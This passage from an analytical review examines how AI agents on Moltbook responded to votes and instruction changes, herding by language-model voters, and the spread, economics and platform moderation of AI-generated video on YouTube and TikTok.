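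The average was about zero. Li and colleagues also repeated the calculation after randomly shuffling the scores within each block (a permutation baseline). The real and shuffled results were almost the same, both for meaning and for short sequences of words. Agents' writing also became no more similar to the posts they had commented on.

| | Comparison with the persona | Comparison with earlier scores |
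|---|---|---|
| Question | Do posts move away from the agent's description of itself? | Do posts move towards what earned votes? |
| Sample | 9,214 agents with a persona and at least three posts | Agents with at least two blocks of ten posts |
| Control | None | The same posts with shuffled scores |
| Result | Similarity fell by 26% | No movement beyond the baseline |

Both results can be true, because an agent can abandon its persona without moving towards what its audience likes. It is still unclear whether approval caused the change that Feng and colleagues observed, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

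Agents moved away from their personas over time. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between an agent's persona and all its posts and comments to date fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Dividing an agent's posts at almost any date might therefore show a fall. Feng and colleagues did not compare dividing at the most upvoted post with dividing at a randomly chosen one.

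Second, the paper describes no step that removed minting commands from this test. Suppose an agent's ordinary posts have a similarity of 0.40 with its persona and its minting commands have a similarity of 0.05. If minting commands rose from 16% to 41% of its posts, average similarity would fall from 0.34 to 0.26, almost exactly the reported change, even if the agent never looked at votes.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents post more after their most upvoted post. This was true of the agents with the most karma, which wrote about 60% of their posts afterwards, but agents in the middle of the ranking wrote only about 35%. If the most upvoted post came at a random point, about half of an agent's posts would follow it, so typical agents posted less afterwards than chance would predict. Older posts have also had longer to collect votes, which could make an agent's top post more likely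 to be an early one.

The test by Li and colleagues is better evidence on approval because it has a control, but it could miss a modest effect. Since most posts get few votes or none, the "high" and "low" posts in a block may differ by a single vote. The test includes only agents with at least 20 posts, while agents in Feng and colleagues' data averaged seven, so the result describes unusually prolific accounts. Agents that post in rapid bursts may also write their next ten posts before most of the votes arrive.

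It is also unclear whether the agents were looking at their scores. In the simulated search competitions, language models copied the winner when their prompts included the latest rankings, but until March, Moltbook's checklist had no step for agents to check replies to their own posts. Even an agent that studied its scores would have learned little, because votes depended only weakly on what it wrote.

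### What the instruction files changed

Agents did change their behaviour when the site changed their instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of three instruction files to identify six changes, then compared activity before and after each one. Five of the six had visible effects:

| Date in 2026 | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Agents check the site every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Share of posts with any comments fell from 90% to 32% |
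| 8 February | New agents limited on their first day to 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | Average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Puzzles to verify new posts, and looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day, and spam from 8.3% to 15.6% of posts |
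| About 1 March | New checklist, including advice not to post "just because it's been a while" | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents obey hard limits and explicit checklist steps but ignore general advice. The first half is fairly convincing, although new agents still averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, above the supposed limit of three. The second half is weaker, because the March fall in posting followed a piece of advice. The new checklist also asked agents to upvote things they enjoyed, but over the next four days the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. Making replies to one's own posts the top priority had no visible effect in that time.

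There was no comparison group either, and the site was growing and shrinking for other reasons. The fall in March, for example, partly reversed the surge of late February. Zerhoudi and colleagues also didn't measure how agents respond to votes, so their results can't be compared directly with those on approval. Still, swings of 50% or more followed several of the changes, while Li and colleagues found no effect of votes on content.

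Some habits survived every change, including a flattering tone and much the same vocabulary in every community. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these to the underlying language models. If they are right, editing the instruction files can change how much agents post and where, but has less influence over how they write. A platform for people can change what creators earn from a video, but it has no instruction files to edit.

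### An audience that follows itself

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) tests how language models vote when they can see earlier votes. The design follows Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs and only some could see how often others had downloaded each one.

Hashemi and colleagues generated 48 new songs and gave agents only the titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without seeing other agents' recommendations. Another 16 groups of 720 saw running totals of recommendations, and half of those groups also saw the most recommended songs listed first. Each group's totals started at zero, so the researchers could check whether the same songs received the most recommendations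 each time.

They measured how far each group's recommendations moved from the independent ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is a song's share of recommendations in the group and q is its share among independent agents. If two songs have independent shares of 60% and 40%, a group that splits 65 to 35 has a divergence of 0.005, and one that splits 90 to 10 has 0.226. The measure grows much faster than the shift in shares, so a divergence nine times as large does not mean that the shares moved nine times as far.

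The models' average divergence was about nine times that of the people in Music Lab when agents saw totals in random order, and about four times when the list was sorted by popularity. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did for all 13 models with the sorted list and for 12 with the random one. In 15 of 16 human groups, later listeners moved back towards the songs that people liked independently. The models showed no consistent correction of this kind.

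More capable models herded less. With the ordered list, GPT-5's divergence was close to the human figure, while the divergence for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, was more than eight times as large. Newer models may therefore herd less than these did. The comparison with people is loose because people heard the songs and downloaded them, whereas the agents read lyrics and always assessed exactly four songs. Each group of agents ran a single model, so an audience of mixed models might behave differently.

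In a simple model, whether a herd corrects itself depends on how many voters follow the leader. Suppose 60% of voters prefer post A and 40% prefer post B, but a fraction h of voters back whichever post is ahead. If B leads, the next vote goes to B with probability h + 0.4(1 − h). With h at 10%, that probability is 46%, so A eventually catches up. With h at 30%, it is 58%, and B's lead tends to grow. The probability passes 50% when h exceeds one-sixth.

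An audience of agents can spoil a popularity ranking in two ways. In the songs experiment, agents voted readily but followed earlier votes, so the totals reflected less independent judgement than their size suggested. On Moltbook, most agents didn't vote, so a few early votes determined the order of the feed. In both cases, a producer gains more from an early lead than from content that suits the audience better, so it has little reason to improve or specialise. A platform could weaken this effect by hiding totals from a random sample of voters and ranking posts only by that sample's votes.

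## AI-generated video on YouTube and TikTok, 2025 to 2026

Moltbook's feeds depended on votes mostly from other agents. On YouTube and TikTok, learned rankers choose videos for human viewers, and AI tools now produce many of those videos.

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, estimate that text-to-video services will generate between 6.2 and 9.5 billion videos in 2026. They combined their own counts on two services with six providers' published figures, and more than half of the lower estimate comes from a single service, Grok Imagine. Many generated videos never reach a feed, so the estimate is only a rough guide to what people see. It also leaves out a newer method. *After One-Click Video* (2026) describes how people began using Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2026, to write programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame without a video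 model. One co-author can make three to five such videos a day while checking each one. YouTube and TikTok have published no figures on these videos.

### Where the 59% figure comes from

In June 2026, Constantin (2026), among others, reported that nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users were AI slop, or low-quality AI content made in bulk. The figure comes from *The TikTok AI Slop Report* by Kapwing, a company that runs an AI-driven video editor.

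In May 2026, Kapwing opened a new TikTok account, reviewed the first 500 videos on its "For You" page by hand and classed 294 of them (59%) as slop. A separate part of the study covers 10,742 videos from the pages of popular tags. The summary line of Constantin's article mistakenly applies the 59% to this larger sample, and one of Kapwing's own headings gives the new-account figure as "one in three" rather than 59%.

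Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality content made to farm views or sway opinion, but it counted any video with obvious AI-generated visuals, plus low-quality compilations with clearly AI-written scripts and voiceovers. This method would include a careful AI animation and miss an AI video realistic enough to fool the person sorting. The 59% is therefore closer to a measure of visible AI use than of poor quality.

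All 500 videos came from one account, and a feed reacts to what its user does, so the margin of error of about four percentage points for a random sample doesn't apply. Anyone sorting videos by hand has to watch each for a moment, and TikTok's ranker may have treated time spent on AI videos as interest in them. TikTok also shows new users popular content for a broad audience until it learns their tastes, so the figure doesn't describe an established user's feed. Kapwing claims that TikTok shows nearly three times as much slop as YouTube, but it compared the May 2026 test with one from 2025, in which 104 of the first 500 YouTube Shorts, or 21%, were slop.

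The tag pages are more useful for showing where AI video is concentrated. Slop made up 57.4% of children's videos, about a third of those in science, health and history, and under 2% in fitness, music and fashion. AI tools can probably make animation and narrated explainers cheaply, but a fashion video usually needs a person wearing the clothes.

### Other counts

Three independent counts used different methods. The research group AI Forensics examined top search results in Spain, Germany and Poland for *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025). The New York Times watched popular children's channels on YouTube, then recorded which Shorts the platform recommended, according to The Star's *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* (2026). For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from four platforms by searching for five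 words about AI and 15 others, such as "flood", "war" and "trump".

| Count | What it sampled | Share that was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kapwing, May 2026 | First 500 TikTok videos on a new account | 59% |
| Kapwing, 2025 | First 500 YouTube Shorts on a new account | 21% |
| New York Times, early 2026 | Shorts in one 15-minute session after a nursery-rhyme video | Over 40% |
| AI Forensics, June 2025 | Top TikTok search results | About 25% |
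| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | TikTok posts found with the 15 news words | 11% carried an AI label |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, August 2026 | YouTube Shorts found with the 15 news words | 5% carried an AI label |

The figures in the last two rows are too low because many AI posts have no label. Rijsbosch and colleagues also checked 500 posts by hand. Platforms had labelled at most half of the AI-generated posts found with the news words, so the true share on TikTok was probably at least double the 11%. None of these samples represents a whole platform, but together they suggest that AI video is common in both feeds and that its share varies a great deal by subject.

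Kapwing reports that TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. By August 2026 the total had passed 3 billion, according to 凤凰网's *先生成后治理 美媒：AI垃圾内容泛滥成灾 科技巨头也坐不住了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. Without the number of all uploads or views, neither total shows how much of TikTok's video is AI-generated.

### Why bulk production pays

A student named Garilao told Michigan Public (2025) that he had made $9,000 from his YouTube channel in one month. He spent one or two hours on each video, using ChatGPT to draw the characters and Kling, a Chinese video generator, to animate them. Kapwing, an outside party, estimated that one of the most popular slop channels on YouTube earned $4.25 million a year. YouTube has since stopped paying that channel.

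Most bulk producers don't expect any particular video to succeed. A speaker in a July 2026 discussion at Brookings (2026), a US think tank, said online tutorials on making AI videos for children told viewers, "Just make them at scale and something will trend". Suppose one video in 500 earns $2,000 and the rest earn nothing, so the average is $4. A producer can then profit by making thousands of videos at $1 each, but would lose money at $100 each. Game-theoretic models in which each producer makes a single item leave out this strategy.

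Platforms also contribute to the supply of AI video. TikTok pays creators through its Creator Rewards Program, which requires 100,000 views in the past 30 days. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) argues that this requirement makes viral AI content attractive to produce. YouTube has built Google's Veo 3 video generator into Shorts.

Producers with higher costs feel the competition. Pete Kelly, who runs a history channel, told 404 Media that rivals could now make in a day what used to take six months, often with inaccurate visuals. In the Tullock contest, rising AI output can eventually make a human with Kelly's costs stop producing. Kelly said he fears this, but counting how many people have stopped would require data on channels that no longer post.

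### What the channels copy

DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels with synthetic news presenters, automated narration and occasional invented events. The channels published identical or near-identical videos on coordinated schedules. On TikTok, about two dozen accounts posted 400 videos in which AI-generated voices of Donald Trump and Elon Musk made vaguely motivational statements. According to 404 Media, the videos drew more than 700 million views, an average of about 1.75 million each.

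Coordinated channels may well have one owner posting the same thing several times, so their similarity isn't necessarily homogenisation. Channels that change subject to follow an audience are better evidence of convergence. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, found 26 YouTube channels using false claims and AI images to profit from the trial of the musician Sean Combs. One of them, Pak Gov Update, had recently switched to the subject. Its video with an invented quotation from Jay-Z drew 113,000 views.

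*Chameleon Channels* (2025) studied YouTube accounts that new owners bought for their existing audiences and then switched to a different subject. It estimated that about 0.25% of channels changed purpose in the first three months of 2025, and channels that used AI were more likely to do so.

### News of a collapse that didn't happen

One group of channels makes money from political division. Stan (2026), in *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom*, describes formulaic videos claiming that companies are fleeing California, shops are running out of food and teachers are quitting in large numbers. One channel falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in the state. Semafor's *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* found that many such accounts get few views and soon stop posting, while others get tens or hundreds of thousands of views on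 a video. Views are similarly uneven among children's videos.

*Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a related business in which real people read AI-written partisan scripts to camera. One host, who goes by "William" and sits at a kitchen table, has more than 14 million views. His video about a supposed celebrity exodus from New York under its Democratic mayor, Zohran Mamdani, drew more than 474,000. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* traced one large network of such channels to a single operator. Most of its videos attacked Democratic politicians, often inaccurately, and the network drew more engagement than the YouTube channels of the Washington Post, the New Yorker and the Boston Globe, according to The Next Web.

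The operators may care more about attention than about party. Global News reported that two Canadian channels with paid hosts published content leaning both left and right, much of it exaggerating the effects of the trade war with the United States. This supports the mechanism publishers described after Facebook's 2018 ranking change, in which provocative content does better. But outsiders can see the channels' views but not their income, and nobody has compared these channels with ones on calm subjects that are equally cheap to make. The Trump and Musk voices show that bland content can also draw a huge audience. So it is unclear whether YouTube's ranker favours divisive content or whether large numbers of people choose to watch it.

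### Removing channels

YouTube's public position changed in early 2026. In a January letter quoted in Boing Boing's *YouTube cracks down on AI slop* (2026), YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, named "managing AI slop" as a priority. He also noted that once-odd trends such as watching other people play video games had become mainstream, and said the company had "learned not to impose any preconceived notions" on creators. That month YouTube deleted or emptied 16 leading AI channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to Digital Camera World's *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"*.

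A much larger removal appears in a paper by Google researchers. Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, report that in six months a system at "a major Online Video Platform" terminated 50,000 clusters of accounts, comprising 130,000 channels. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* explains how it works:

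1. One component groups accounts that probably share infrastructure, such as the same upload script.
2. A classifier looks for scripted, templated stories and for publishing too frequent for a person.
3. If enough accounts in a group reuse the same template, the system removes the whole group.

The paper doesn't name the platform, but according to the newsletter Inside the Creator Economy there is "near-zero chance it's not YouTube". 凤凰网 carried YouTube's reply that academic research doesn't reflect all its safeguards, including protections for people who use AI tools legitimately. A second version of the abstract, by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), has no removal figures. It describes a framework for sorting suspicious channels, tested on 16,250 candidates, with a false-positive rate below 0.05%.

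Fewer than 1% of the 50,000 cluster removals were overturned. That could still be almost 500 clusters, and it counts only owners who appealed and won. The clusters averaged 2.6 channels, about what a legitimate studio with a main channel and a couple of spin-offs would have. Such a studio's channels would also share templates and upload schedules. A successful appeal doesn't bring back the views a channel lost while it was down.

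TikTok also removed more than 377,000 individual videos for breaking its AI rules in the first three months of 2026, far fewer than the 3 billion it has labelled.

These removals rest mostly on rules about spam. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that eight platforms, including YouTube and TikTok, explicitly apply their ordinary content rules to AI posts. The Next Web pointed out that YouTube cited spam and deceptive practices, not inaccuracy, when it took down channels in the paid-actor network. YouTube acted after Semafor's article, although a research group called Riddance had been tracking the network since June. A false story from a single, carefully run channel could escape this kind of enforcement.

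### Pay, labels, reach and surveys

Cutting off payment directly reduces the incentive to make many videos in the hope that one trends, because a video that trends then earns nothing. In July 2025, YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content". According to PPC Land, the company described this as a clarification with no new restrictions. None of the people 404 Media interviewed about AI history videos had noticed any effect.

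Labels are weaker because they leave the video in the feed. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded realistic images and videos from ten AI tools. After 24 hours, TikTok had labelled 10 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Across four platforms the rate was 61%, although nearly all the files carried machine-readable signs of AI origin. Some platforms missed content from other companies' tools, and most removed many of the signs after upload, so a video that someone downloads and posts elsewhere may go unlabelled there. Rijsbosch and colleagues also cite studies in which labels reduced engagement. If that holds on these platforms, producers gain by not disclosing AI use, and labels mainly disadvantage honest producers.

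Platforms can change how much AI-generated video people see by recommending less of it. Snapchat went furthest, announcing that it would no longer recommend wholly AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its public video feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Can the apps stop AI slop?*). TikTok lets users choose to see more or less AI content, explaining that "many people enjoy content made with AI tools". In December 2026, Qué!'s *Meta, YouTube y el resto de plataformas declaran la guerra* (2026) reported that Meta, YouTube and TikTok were tightening their rules on labels, payment and reach.

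YouTube has also been testing surveys that ask viewers to rate videos as AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reports concerns that the answers may be inaccurate and that Google might use them to train its own video models. The surveys are close to Immorlica and colleagues' proposal to ask users about quality, but slop isn't quite the same as low quality. If YouTube used the answers in its ranking, a dull video with a human presenter could do better than a good animated one that viewers mistook for AI.

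No study has measured the share of AI video in one platform's feed before and after any of these steps, so their effect on what people see is unknown.

### Creators who don't show their faces

The side effects are a little clearer, though the evidence is mostly testimony. "Faceless" channels, such as voiceover explainers and ambient music, never show their makers on camera and existed long before generative AI. According to Constantin, YouTube's ranker now favours hosts on camera, and faceless creators whose work is entirely human-made say the crackdown has penalised them. Outsiders can't distinguish a deliberate penalty from a change in viewers' tastes or ordinary competition with the AI channels.

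If the ranker does favour faces, it sorts these producers badly, because it puts "William", who reads an AI-written script, ahead of a person who researches, writes and narrates a documentary without appearing in it. It would also reward hiring a presenter, which costs a large network relatively little per view.

### How producers adapted

Producers may already know how to get past duplicate filters. Liu and colleagues write that coordinated spammers use generative AI to make unique, localised variations of the same material, which defeats systems that check one file at a time. A rule against copies can therefore increase measured variety in a feed while the stories stay the same.

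Hired presenters look like another adaptation, but the dates are inconclusive. Paid hosts seem to have appeared on the Canadian channels in August 2025, one month after YouTube renamed its monetisation rule and five months before its prominent removals. Operators may have been reacting to the rule, or may have found that viewers trust a human face. After Semafor's report on the paid-actor network, some of the network's channels displayed a notice that YouTube had removed them, while their owners appeared to have deleted or emptied others. It is not known whether those owners left the business or opened new channels, which is easy to do because ready-made channels are for sale.

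It is hard to show that any of these measures changed what producers make, because when a platform applies its rules everywhere at once, there is no comparison group. The counts do not establish an equilibrium either. If YouTube removed 130,000 channels in six months and 130,000 new ones opened, the number of slop channels would hold steady even though no producer had settled on a strategy. The tools also keep changing. OpenAI closed its Sora video app in 2026, shortly after Coignion and colleagues finished recording its public feed.

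It is also hard to tell how much of this content comes from generative agents and how much from people using AI tools, because a feed shows only finished videos. An account that posts every ten minutes is probably using software to upload, but that software could be following a schedule a person wrote or choosing each subject from the previous night's view counts. Garilao thought up his own stories, and the paid-actor network employed people throughout. AI Forensics studied TikTok accounts that it called "agentic" in August 2025 and found that fewer than half of their posts had any label.
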